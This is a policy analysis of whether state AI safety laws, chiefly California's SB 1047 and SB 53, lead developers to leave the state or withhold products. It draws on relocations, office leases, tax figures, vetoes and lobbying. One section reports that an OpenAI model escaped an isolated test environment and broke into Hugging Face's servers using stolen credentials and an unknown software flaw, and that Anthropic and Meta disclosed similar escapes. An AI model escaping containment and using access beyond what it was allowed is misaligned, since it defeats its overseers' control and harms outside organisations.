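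Mark Gurman of Bloomberg saw the delay as an attempt to put pressure on the Commission and thought it would last at least five months, according to van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) called the law a pretext. It argued that Siri AI was probably unfinished, since many languages were missing even from the test version, and guessed that Europeans would get it in spring 2027. Apple has also delayed Siri for reasons unrelated to EU law. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American class action over the assistant's late arrival (MacRumors, 2026).

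Yet Apple did offer Siri AI to Europeans on its Mac computers and Vision headsets. The Digital Markets Act's platform duties apply to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's. An unfinished product or a missing language would have affected the Mac as well, so the law probably influenced where Apple released the assistant. The missing languages made the loss smaller, because many Europeans could not have used Siri AI in their own language anyway.

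Companies also stagger launches when no law prevents them from launching everywhere at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced AI features that would launch first in the United States and reach other countries over the following weeks. It did not mention regulation. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta opened paid access to a later version that July only to American developers. If a European regulator had criticized Meta that month, the schedule could easily have looked like a response.

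### What the cases have in common

Companies that withdrew a whole service were mostly small, and the market they left was a minor part of their business, as with Kraken in New York and Bluesky in Mississippi. Better-funded competitors usually stayed and either complied or waited for the courts to rule. Pornhub is the main exception. It left much larger states because age checks drove away most of its visitors.

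The size of the European market did little to stop companies from withholding features. Apple and Meta withheld AI products from 450 million Europeans, more than 11 times the population of California, while continuing to sell phones and advertising there. Since a new feature earns little at first, a company loses little revenue by withholding it while waiting for a clearer rule or negotiating for a more lenient one.

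Penalties per user encourage blocking because a company can cut its liability almost to zero by identifying and excluding the residents of one state. Bluesky reduced its possible fine by up to $10,000 for each resident it turned away, and a face filter that nobody in Illinois can use creates no claims there. The BitLicense's cost was mostly fixed rather than per user, but companies could still avoid the duty entirely by leaving New York.

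By 2025, there were few examples of companies withholding products because of AI safety rules. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) included keeping products out of the EU market among the ways a company might lawfully avoid the AI Act. They found little documented avoidance of any kind so far, because the act was new. Llama 4 is the only European case above in which the company, Meta, cited the AI Act as its reason for withholding a product. The other cases arose mainly from privacy and competition law.

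### Which of these conditions the California bills shared

SB 1047 did not require developers to get a license, so no regulator could have left an application unanswered for years, as New York's did with Bittrex. But a developer unsure how a court would interpret "unreasonable risk" might have postponed a release in California, much as Meta did in Europe when it could not predict how regulators would act.

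The bill also exposed developers to very large damages, but not to a fixed sum for each user. Its fines depended on computing costs, so blocking access for a million Californians would not have lowered the maximum.

California is unlikely to lose a whole chatbot, because the companies that SB 1047 covered were mostly large and the state has about twice as many people as New York State. A late launch of a new model or feature is more plausible. The Apple and Sora cases suggest a delay of three to five months, though the Llama case suggests it could last much longer. Not every developer expected to need a delay. As Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out, Anthropic had concluded that the amended bill presented "a feasible compliance burden".

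SB 53 imposes almost none of the conditions that led companies to withhold products. It requires no license, sets no penalty per user, and does not require developers to open their products to rivals or check their customers' identities. A developer that delayed releasing a model in California to avoid writing a transparency report would save very little.

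## What developers did after SB 53 became law

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect eleven months ago, on 1 January 2026. None of five leading American developers appears to have moved its headquarters out of the state in response. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded there quickly. xAI came closest to leaving when it came under a Texan parent company, for reasons unrelated to the law.

| Developer | Registered in | Headquarters | Change in California, 2025–26 | First public safety framework |
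|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco | Large expansion | 2023 |
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco | Expansion, including in Silicon Valley | 2023 |
| Google | Delaware | Mountain View | Headquarters stayed | 2024 |
| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park | Headquarters stayed | 2025 |
| xAI | Nevada | Palo Alto before its merger with SpaceX | Came under a parent with headquarters in Texas | 2025 |

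### Where the five companies are

The evidence is most detailed for Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists its principal executive offices on Market Street in San Francisco. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that the company had 160 people in a 17,000-square-foot building in the city in 2023. Anthropic has since taken nearly 1 million square feet in the Financial District, including space at 300 Howard Street, leased for 13 years, that it will occupy in stages during 2027. Its staff across all locations grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026.

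A developer that expected to leave California over SB 53 would be unlikely to sign an office lease that runs to about 2040, even though it could sublet the space and move.

Anthropic is also growing outside California. In July it completed a lease on a 466,000-square-foot building in Manhattan, where it had previously occupied 15,000 square feet (The Real Deal, *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease*, 2026). It has also expanded in Seattle (Seattle DJC, *Anthropic expands footprint at Dexter Yard*, 2026) and in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Petersen, *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies*, 2026). New York has its own frontier AI law, so avoiding such laws cannot be the reason for the Manhattan lease, though opponents of SB 53 could see the overall expansion as the start of a gradual drift away from California.

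Anthropic is also the developer least likely to leave over SB 53, because it supported the bill. In its September 2025 endorsement, the company wrote that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Its decision to stay is therefore weaker evidence about the flight argument than the decisions of companies that resisted regulation.

OpenAI is a better test, since it had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. It kept its headquarters in San Francisco and leased more space in Silicon Valley. Neely (2026), in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, lists OpenAI among the companies whose large leases helped lower Silicon Valley's office vacancy to 14.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026. But OpenAI had promised the state's attorney general during its 2025 restructuring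 that it would stay in California, so it was not entirely free to leave.

Google and Meta kept their headquarters in Mountain View and Menlo Park. Neither publishes a count of its employees by state, so a slow transfer of AI researchers out of California would be hard to detect. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, that Meta had considered moving its legal registration from Delaware to Texas. That change concerned corporate law and would not have moved any of Meta's operations out of California.

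The changes at xAI had other causes. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX would move its headquarters from Hawthorne, near Los Angeles, to Texas. He blamed a new California law that stops school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity. The next month he said California should probably pass SB 1047. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which Musk explained by his plan to put data centers in orbit. PitchBook (2026) describes xAI as a division of SpaceX.

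A list of AI companies headquartered in California might therefore show one fewer after SB 53 took effect, although the law had nothing to do with the change. The merger also didn't help xAI avoid the law, because affiliates' revenue counts toward the law's revenue threshold and SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year.

### Frameworks and access to models

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors and handles risks from its internal use of a model. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats,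 and loss of control of an AI system.

xAI published a new framework dated 31 December, the day before the law took effect. OpenAI, Google and Meta already had public frameworks, under the names Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework and Frontier AI Framework. All five companies had therefore done much of the required writing before California could penalize them for not doing it. An existing framework satisfies SB 53 only if it covers everything on the statute's list, however, so having one does not prove full compliance.

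In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI had promised in its published framework for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation was right, OpenAI stayed in California and fell short of its own commitments, rather than moving or giving up the California market.

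No developer appears to have withheld a frontier model from California while offering it in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic list availability by country and treat the United States as a single market. A missing chatbot would also have been hard to hide, since many of the developers' employees, customers and critics live in California, though a delay of a few days for a minor feature could have gone unnoticed.

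xAI's conduct shows another way to resist a disclosure law. On 29 December 2025 it sued California over a different statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. A company that objects to a state's rule can challenge it in court while continuing to sell there, and if it wins, it keeps both its customers and its secrets.

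### What the property and funding figures can show

AI companies occupied a tenth of San Francisco's office market by August 2026, according to CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco’s Office Market* (2026). Tenants of all kinds had leased about 6.4 million square feet in the city by June. At that pace, the year's total would reach 15.3 million, comparable to the 1996 peak, according to The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026).

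Vacancy rates are less useful because the sources disagree on whether they are rising or falling. The property firm CBRE found that San Francisco's rate fell from 34.7 to 29.7 percent in the year to the second quarter, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). Kaufman cites later figures of under 20 percent from CoStar and 26.8 percent from Yardi, whose figure had risen slightly over the year. CoStar and Yardi count different sets of buildings. Kaufman's explanation is that AI companies fill the best offices in a few blocks while older buildings elsewhere stay empty. AI companies keep taking space, which matters more for the flight argument than whether the whole city has recovered.

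Anthropic and OpenAI together received more than half of all the venture capital invested in California in 2026, according to PitchBook figures that Kaufman cites. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic to give $50M to charity, as it seeks $1.3 trillion valuation* (Sos, 2026) reported that the company was seeking that valuation in its public offering. With that much cash, Anthropic could have paid for new offices and generous relocation packages almost anywhere, so lack of money does not explain why it stayed.

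These figures count against the broad claim that any state safety law will drive AI developers away, but they are weak evidence about SB 1047. SB 53 requires published documents and caps fines at $1 million, while SB 1047 would have imposed training duties, audits and uncapped damages. Someone who thought SB 1047's provisions would drive developers out could still have predicted, as could a supporter of the bill, that developers would stay in 2026 under SB 53.

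The AI boom makes the law's effect harder to isolate. San Francisco might have gained even more offices and investment without SB 53, and the growth of a few companies could hide the loss of many small ones. As with the privacy act, economists have no clean comparison group, because the law also covers out-of-state companies that sell to Californians. The Bay Area's share of world AI funding is more informative than the dollar totals, because a worldwide boom alone would not raise it, but the share's rise between 2023 and 2025 came before the law took effect.

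Eleven months is also a short time to move a company. Tesla announced its move to Texas 17 months after Musk first threatened to leave.

If AI companies begin to leave, housing may be part of the reason. San Francisco's median house price rose 29 percent in a year, to $2.39 million in October 2026, according to Kaufman. Rents rose 14 percent between March and July, and the mayor declared a rent emergency in September. A company that moved its junior staff to a cheaper city in 2027 could have a good reason unrelated to safety law.

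### The founders who moved over a tax

Some prominent technology founders moved themselves or their businesses out of California around the time SB 53 took effect, reportedly because of a proposed tax on billionaires. A health workers' union had proposed a ballot measure that would impose a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of people worth more than about $1 billion who were living in California on 1 January 2026.

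By coincidence, SB 53 took effect on the same day. Billionaires who wanted to avoid the tax had to leave before then, so anyone counting departures around New Year could mistakenly blame SB 53 for moves prompted by the tax. In December 2025 and January 2026, newspapers reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had moved some of their personal companies out of the state, and that the investor Peter Thiel had expanded his presence in Miami.

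Someone worth $200 billion would owe $10 billion under the proposed tax, 10,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation. A billionaire could avoid the tax by leaving California in time, but a developer that left would still be subject to SB 53 if it kept its Californian customers.

The moves support one part of the opponents' case, because they suggest that very rich people respond quickly when a state threatens them with a large bill they can avoid by moving. But Google's headquarters remained in Mountain View, even though Page and Brin together control a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

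### Frontier laws in New York and Illinois

By October 2026, California was one of three states with a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a free-market think tank, considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

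The New York and Illinois laws reduce what a developer could gain by withholding a model from California. A developer that still sells in those two states has to write a framework and set up a system for reporting incidents anyway. It would save only the cost of requirements specific to California, such as filing with a separate agency, and would lose all its California revenue.

To avoid all three laws by withholding its product, a developer would have to give up customers in states with about a fifth of the country's population and a quarter of its economic output. If its sales in those states matched their share of the economy, the large hypothetical developer would lose about $2.1 billion in yearly profit, compared with $1.2 billion if it withheld its product from California alone.

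A developer would gain even less by relocating. The two largest pools of AI workers in CBRE's comparison, the Bay Area and the New York area, are now both in states with frontier AI laws. A developer that moved staff to Dallas or Seattle instead would still have release duties in any of the three states where it kept selling.

Opponents can reply that complying with three states' laws costs more than complying with one. The laws differ in details such as reporting deadlines, and each adds lawyers' fees and another agency to deal with. The added cost is a reasonable argument for a single federal standard but a poor one for leaving California, since a company that left would still face the other two states' laws.

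The protection covers only duties the states share. If California adopted a much stricter rule than New York and Illinois, a developer could again save a substantial amount by avoiding California alone.

### OpenAI's request after the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the AI escaped from an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. No person had directed the attack.

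The breach fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and stolen data alone does not qualify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists an amendment that narrowed what developers had to report by limiting certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. It also lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. These concessions made SB 53 easier for developers to accept.

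On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to prevent models from getting around the developer's internal controls.

The duties SB 1047 placed on developers before they released a model were the part of the bill most likely to push research out of the state. Two years after opposing the bill, OpenAI was asking for a broadly similar duty. Its willingness to accept one undermines the idea that any rule on training would make developers leave.

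However, the request was much narrower than SB 1047. Constantin notes that OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could defeat another organization's security and expose its confidential information. A monitoring duty costs far less than a ban on release or uncapped liability. OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after the breach, and any amendment would have bound its competitors too. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days.

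Anthropic told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems, and it began pressing states for tougher laws.

### The September order and the attorney general's lawsuit

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order told agencies to speed up their work on two new laws, one setting up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models and the other creating a public register of AI auditors. It also called for experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws, including ways to shut down a dangerous model. Newsom named four of the experts on 23 September, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading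 experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

The lawsuit relies mainly on laws that are not specific to AI. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, identifies two main claims. One is that OpenAI breached the Unfair Competition Law by deceiving the public about safety. The other is that it created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights everyone shares, here the right to a safe internet. Tess Vartanian, a legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that both arguments were untested in this setting.

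If Bonta wins, giving up profits could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine under SB 53. Moving to Texas would not end the case, because the breach has already happened and OpenAI had its headquarters in San Francisco at the time. At least eight other states had already sued the company over harm they say ChatGPT caused to children and adults.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit singled out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. His statement contained no threat to leave California, and he said OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general and support strong safety standards for the industry.

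### The proposals of 18 November

Two days later, Newsom published recommendations that would restore several duties SB 53 had left out and in places go beyond SB 1047. The state would set basic safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

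| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | The developer's own published framework | Basic standards set by the state |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | None required | Independent testing at every stage |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty | Developer must be able to shut a model down; state could order it in an emergency |
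| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 48 hours; 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Using AI to develop AI | No specific limit | No specific limit | State could impose a cap |

The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that Newsom's report describes several layers of intervention instead of a single off switch. The experts also want the state to license auditors and consider assigning auditors to companies itself. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms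 with the labs.

The proposed cap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human help. The experts would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Those rules could affect the companies' main plans. In Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, Anthropic makes self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

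A cap would give developers a stronger reason to move than anything in SB 53. Under an activity-based cap on research in California, a rival in Seattle could keep going, so developers might accept the loss of productivity from leaving the Bay Area. If the state instead wrote a market-based rule, barring the sale in California of any model whose developer had exceeded the cap, the developer might consider giving up its Californian customers.

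No developer appears to have threatened to leave California over the proposals. Lost Coast Outpost reported that Anthropic welcomed the proposals' attention to independent evaluation. But the proposals are less than three weeks old and not yet a bill, so companies have no definite duties or penalties to weigh. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. In 2024 the main letters predicting that developers would leave came four to six months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. If opponents of a new bill follow a similar schedule, their predictions would come in the spring or summer of 2027.

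## How the threat to leave has affected legislation

A developer can influence the bills of 2027 without moving any employees. If officials believe that a strict law will drive companies out, they may weaken it. The companies then stay, and no one finds out whether the strict law would have made them leave.

The threat can work because a company knows roughly what a rule would cost it and what a move would cost, while officials have to guess at both, partly from what the company tells them. Suppose officials value a rule at $50 million a year and think it might drive out a company whose staff bring in $1.4 billion a year in tax. If the chance of departure is 2 percent, the expected loss is $28 million a year and the rule is worth passing. At 5 percent, the expected loss is $70 million, which is more than the rule is worth. No official can tell a 2 percent chance from a 5 percent one, so a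 letter of concern from the company may be enough to change the decision.

A company that would never leave California can still write a letter threatening to. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. Officials who considered only how likely a company was to leave would mostly ignore them. But a governor also has to think about blame, and people would be far more likely to notice OpenAI leaving San Francisco than a cyberattack that a safety law had prevented.

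Companies may influence legislation without explicitly threatening to leave. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that governments avoid policies that might put off investors, even when no business has asked them to, because job losses automatically hurt officials. That makes such influence very hard to trace.

### What California could lose

California's income tax revenue depends heavily on the share prices of a few companies. Many technology workers receive part of their pay in stock, and their employers withhold state income tax from it. At ten large technology companies, this withholding now comes to roughly $14 billion a year, about 13 percent of the state's total withholding, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). A year earlier, the office had put it at about $10 billion, or 10 percent. In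 *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the office expected the whole personal income tax to raise $152.4 billion in 2025–26.

The $14 billion leaves out Anthropic, whose sale of shares to the public brought in about $1 billion of one-time withholding in November 2026. It probably also leaves out privately held companies, because the analyst behind the earlier estimate used public financial filings (CalMatters, 2026).

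The state budget has little room for lost revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) forecasts a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027–28. Losing the tax on stock pay from an average company among the ten, about $1.4 billion, would increase that deficit by 70 percent. Yu (2026) reports in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that the deficit could reach $15 billion a year by 2028–29. Legislative Analyst Gabe Petek said that closing a gap of that size would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of state services since 2019–20 or passing a very large new tax.

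But an AI safety law puts much less than $14 billion at risk. Of the state's five largest technology companies (Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta), only Google and Meta are among the five leading frontier developers. The tax also depends on where staff work, not where the company has its head office. If a developer moved its headquarters to Austin but its engineers stayed in San Francisco, the engineers would still owe the tax. Engineers who left would also owe California tax on any stock pay they had earned while working there, so the revenue would decline over several years. Corporation tax would change even less, because since 2013 California has taxed most multistate companies according to their sales in the state.

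A fall in share prices threatens this revenue more than any company's departure does. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that if the stock market crashed in 2027, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion, more than twice the tax on stock pay at all ten companies. The threat to leave can still affect legislation because a governor can easily make concessions on a bill but can do nothing about a crash.

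### The veto of SB 1047

Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said of the AI industry, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He was speaking at a Salesforce conference, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that he also spoke of a deep sense of responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

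Newsom's formal reasons for the veto were different. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that most of the world's leading AI companies were in California, and credited the state's universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. He said he took seriously the responsibility to regulate the industry, and did not mention companies leaving.

He then made three objections to the bill:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security.
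- It ignored how people used a model. Strict standards would apply to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's first objection, that the bill left out some companies, would be an unlikely one from a governor worried mainly about companies leaving the state. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

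Newsom's later conduct casts doubt on that objection, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also puts its fullest duties only on the largest developers. SB 53 differed more from the vetoed bill in how much it demanded of those developers, which suggests that the burden on the industry mattered more to him in 2024 than his veto message implied. He may also have changed his mind because of the evidence. Experts he had asked for advice after the veto favored transparency rules in their June 2025 report.

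Someone can worry that a law will burden an industry without believing that the industry will leave. California could lose its lead even if every existing company stayed, because developers might slow down or investors might back companies elsewhere. Newsom's phrase "chilling effect" fits that worry better than a fear of relocation.

Newsom was also under pressure from opponents who were not threatening to leave. They included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source software, and eight California Democrats in Congress, according to Roll Call (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, argued that the bill would "kill California tech", as quoted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. For a governor with national ambitions, opposition from senior members of his own party may have mattered as much as OpenAI's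 letter predicting that engineers would leave. Newsom plainly wanted to keep the industry's lead, but he did not publicly tie the veto to a particular company's threat.

### OpenAI's restructuring

The best-documented link between a company's location and an official's decision comes from a dispute over charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit arm. When it wanted to restructure that arm, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop it.

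In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's planned restructuring. A $19 billion funding deal depended on the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The Journal described the idea as a "last ditch effort", and OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave", as quoted in Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). OpenAI made no public threat, but state officials could read the Journal's report.

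On 27 October OpenAI signed an agreement with Attorney General Rob Bonta, who said he would not oppose the restructuring in court. In a statement to Fortune (2025), he said he had won concessions including "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". PYMNTS, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, reported that Bonta's decision came as Sam Altman promised not to leave.

The written promise is weaker than Bonta's statement suggests. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new for-profit company in California, subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and both boards' duties under Delaware law. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The agreement sets no minimum number of staff in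 California and does not restrict where OpenAI trains its models. If the boards decided that the mission required a move to Texas, OpenAI could argue that 21 days' notice was enough, though Bonta could dispute that in San Francisco Superior Court.

OpenAI's location was clearly part of its agreement with Bonta's office. The two wrote that "as a result of this agreement" the company could now expand in California, and that it generated thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits for the state.

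Bonta won other concessions, however. In May 2025, four months before the report about leaving, pressure from both attorneys general led OpenAI to drop its initial proposal to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The final agreement leaves the nonprofit in control of the company and lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt the release of a model. The nonprofit also received a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The article also reported critics' complaints that the deal had many loopholes.

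OpenAI is registered in Delaware but has its headquarters in San Francisco, so Delaware had few jobs at stake. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also decided not to object (Delaware Attorney General, 2025), so Bonta might have reached the same decision without any promise to stay. The comparison is imperfect, because Delaware earns much of its revenue from registering companies and has its own reasons to keep them satisfied.

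It is also doubtful that leaving would have freed OpenAI from supervision by California's attorney general, who oversees out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI would have kept doing business there. The agreement did not protect the company from later enforcement either, as Bonta sued it thirteen months later over the Hugging Face breach.

### The chatbot bill and the softening of SB 53

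Two weeks after the OpenAI agreement, Wong (2025) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS* that technology companies had bluntly told California's politicians that year that they would leave unless the state backed down from restrictive AI rules. Activists told her the tactic appeared to have worked.

One example was AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products, according to Newsday.

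Newsom's reason is a form of the flight argument in which companies withhold a product rather than relocate. He expected companies that could not guarantee a chatbot's behavior to stop offering it to anyone under 18. His prediction was reasonable whether or not any company had threatened to do so, because developers cannot fully control what their models say. Moving to another state would not have helped a company, since the bill regulated offering chatbots to children, wherever the developer was based.

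There is little evidence that threats to leave caused the veto of AB 1064. Companies were telling policymakers that other states wanted their investment and jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025), the continuation of Wong's story. But that lobbying was about AI rules in general, and opponents of AB 1064 mostly made other arguments. In their veto request, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and its allies complained of vague definitions and unreasonable standards for what a company should know (CCIA, 2025). TechNet's advertisements warned that students would fall behind. Other critics said the bill would have required chatbots to give factually accurate answers, leaving companies and regulators to decide what was true, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

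The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, offered another explanation in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), which blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Spending on that scale can sway a governor even if no company threatens to leave the state.

Newsom also had a milder bill available. SB 243, which he signed the same day, requires companies to tell users that AI companions are not real and to have a procedure for directing people at risk of suicide or self-harm to help. According to Tech Policy Press, CCIA and Chamber of Progress came to support it as an alternative to AB 1064. Tech Policy Press also reported that Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243 because legislators had weakened it so much. Bonta was negotiating with OpenAI at the time, but any concern he had about keeping the company in the state did not stop him from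 backing the stricter AB 1064, which much of the industry opposed.

The softening of SB 53 is even harder to attribute to threats to leave. Legislators cut the maximum fine, narrowed the reporting and whistleblower rules, and dropped outside audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030. Cutting the fine was not necessary to keep developers from leaving. Even the original maximum of $10 million is less than 1 percent of the large hypothetical developer's yearly profit from Californians, too little to justify a move.

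A simpler reason for Wiener to accept the changes was that he needed Newsom's signature. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill with compulsory audits and heavy penalties, so Wiener could expect trouble over a similar one. If fear of losing the industry contributed to that veto, it may have shaped SB 53 indirectly, even if nobody threatened to leave over SB 53 itself.

### The case for listening to employers

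Industry groups and officials can reply that all this is ordinary policymaking. Legislators would be careless to ignore the jobs and tax revenue a law could drive away, and companies know things about those losses that nobody else does. Robert Boykin of TechNet told the Los Angeles Times that California could "strike a better balance" between protecting consumers and allowing responsible growth. The American Innovators Network (2025), another industry group, called AB 1064 well-intentioned but broad and ambiguous. Bonta could point to the year-and-a-half investigation that preceded his decision not to oppose OpenAI.

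This reply is convincing when officials can check what companies tell them. If a company complains that a definition is vague, legislators can read the text and fix it, as they did with SB 1047's perjury clause. CCIA acknowledged that amendments had improved AB 1064, even as it asked for a veto. But officials cannot check a warning that engineers will leave, so they can only weaken the law or take the risk.

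Influence is also unequal, because the parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot cannot threaten to move $1.4 billion of tax revenue to another state. They can apply pressure in other ways, including ballot initiatives, and companies sometimes bargain with groups that represent them. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, was seeking a compromise with OpenAI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) reported that by April, OpenAI and Anthropic were often working with online safety groups on bills and ballot initiatives, with mixed results.

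In 2026, California's tax revenue from technology companies' stock pay rose by about $4 billion a year, so the state had more to lose if developers left. Newsom still ended the year proposing much stricter rules, which suggests that fiscal dependence alone does not make California give in. The Hugging Face breach had made the risks more vivid. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, was also presenting himself as President Trump's opposite on AI, according to Axios.

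### What makes a threat credible

Officials can judge a company's threat to leave partly by what it has done. The threat deserves more weight if the company has already taken a costly step toward leaving, such as leasing offices elsewhere and asking staff to move. The company also needs a suitable place to go, and moving there has to free it from the rule it objects to.

The proposed tax on billionaires met all three conditions. Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, estimated that publicly confirmed departures had already removed nearly 30 percent of the wealth that the tax would reach. They expected the tax to raise about $30 billion, less than a third of an earlier projection. They also estimated that the state would lose more than that in income tax from people who left for good, for a net loss of $38.9 billion in present value. The exact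 figures depend on who has really left and on how courts treat the tax, but at least some billionaires moved rather than only writing letters.

| Dispute | Costly step toward leaving | Somewhere to go | Would moving escape the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | None known | Other AI clusters, with fewer specialists | Possibly the duties before training |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | None known | Other AI clusters, with fewer specialists | Doubtful while it did business in California |
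| AB 1064, 2025 | None known | Other AI clusters, with fewer specialists | No |
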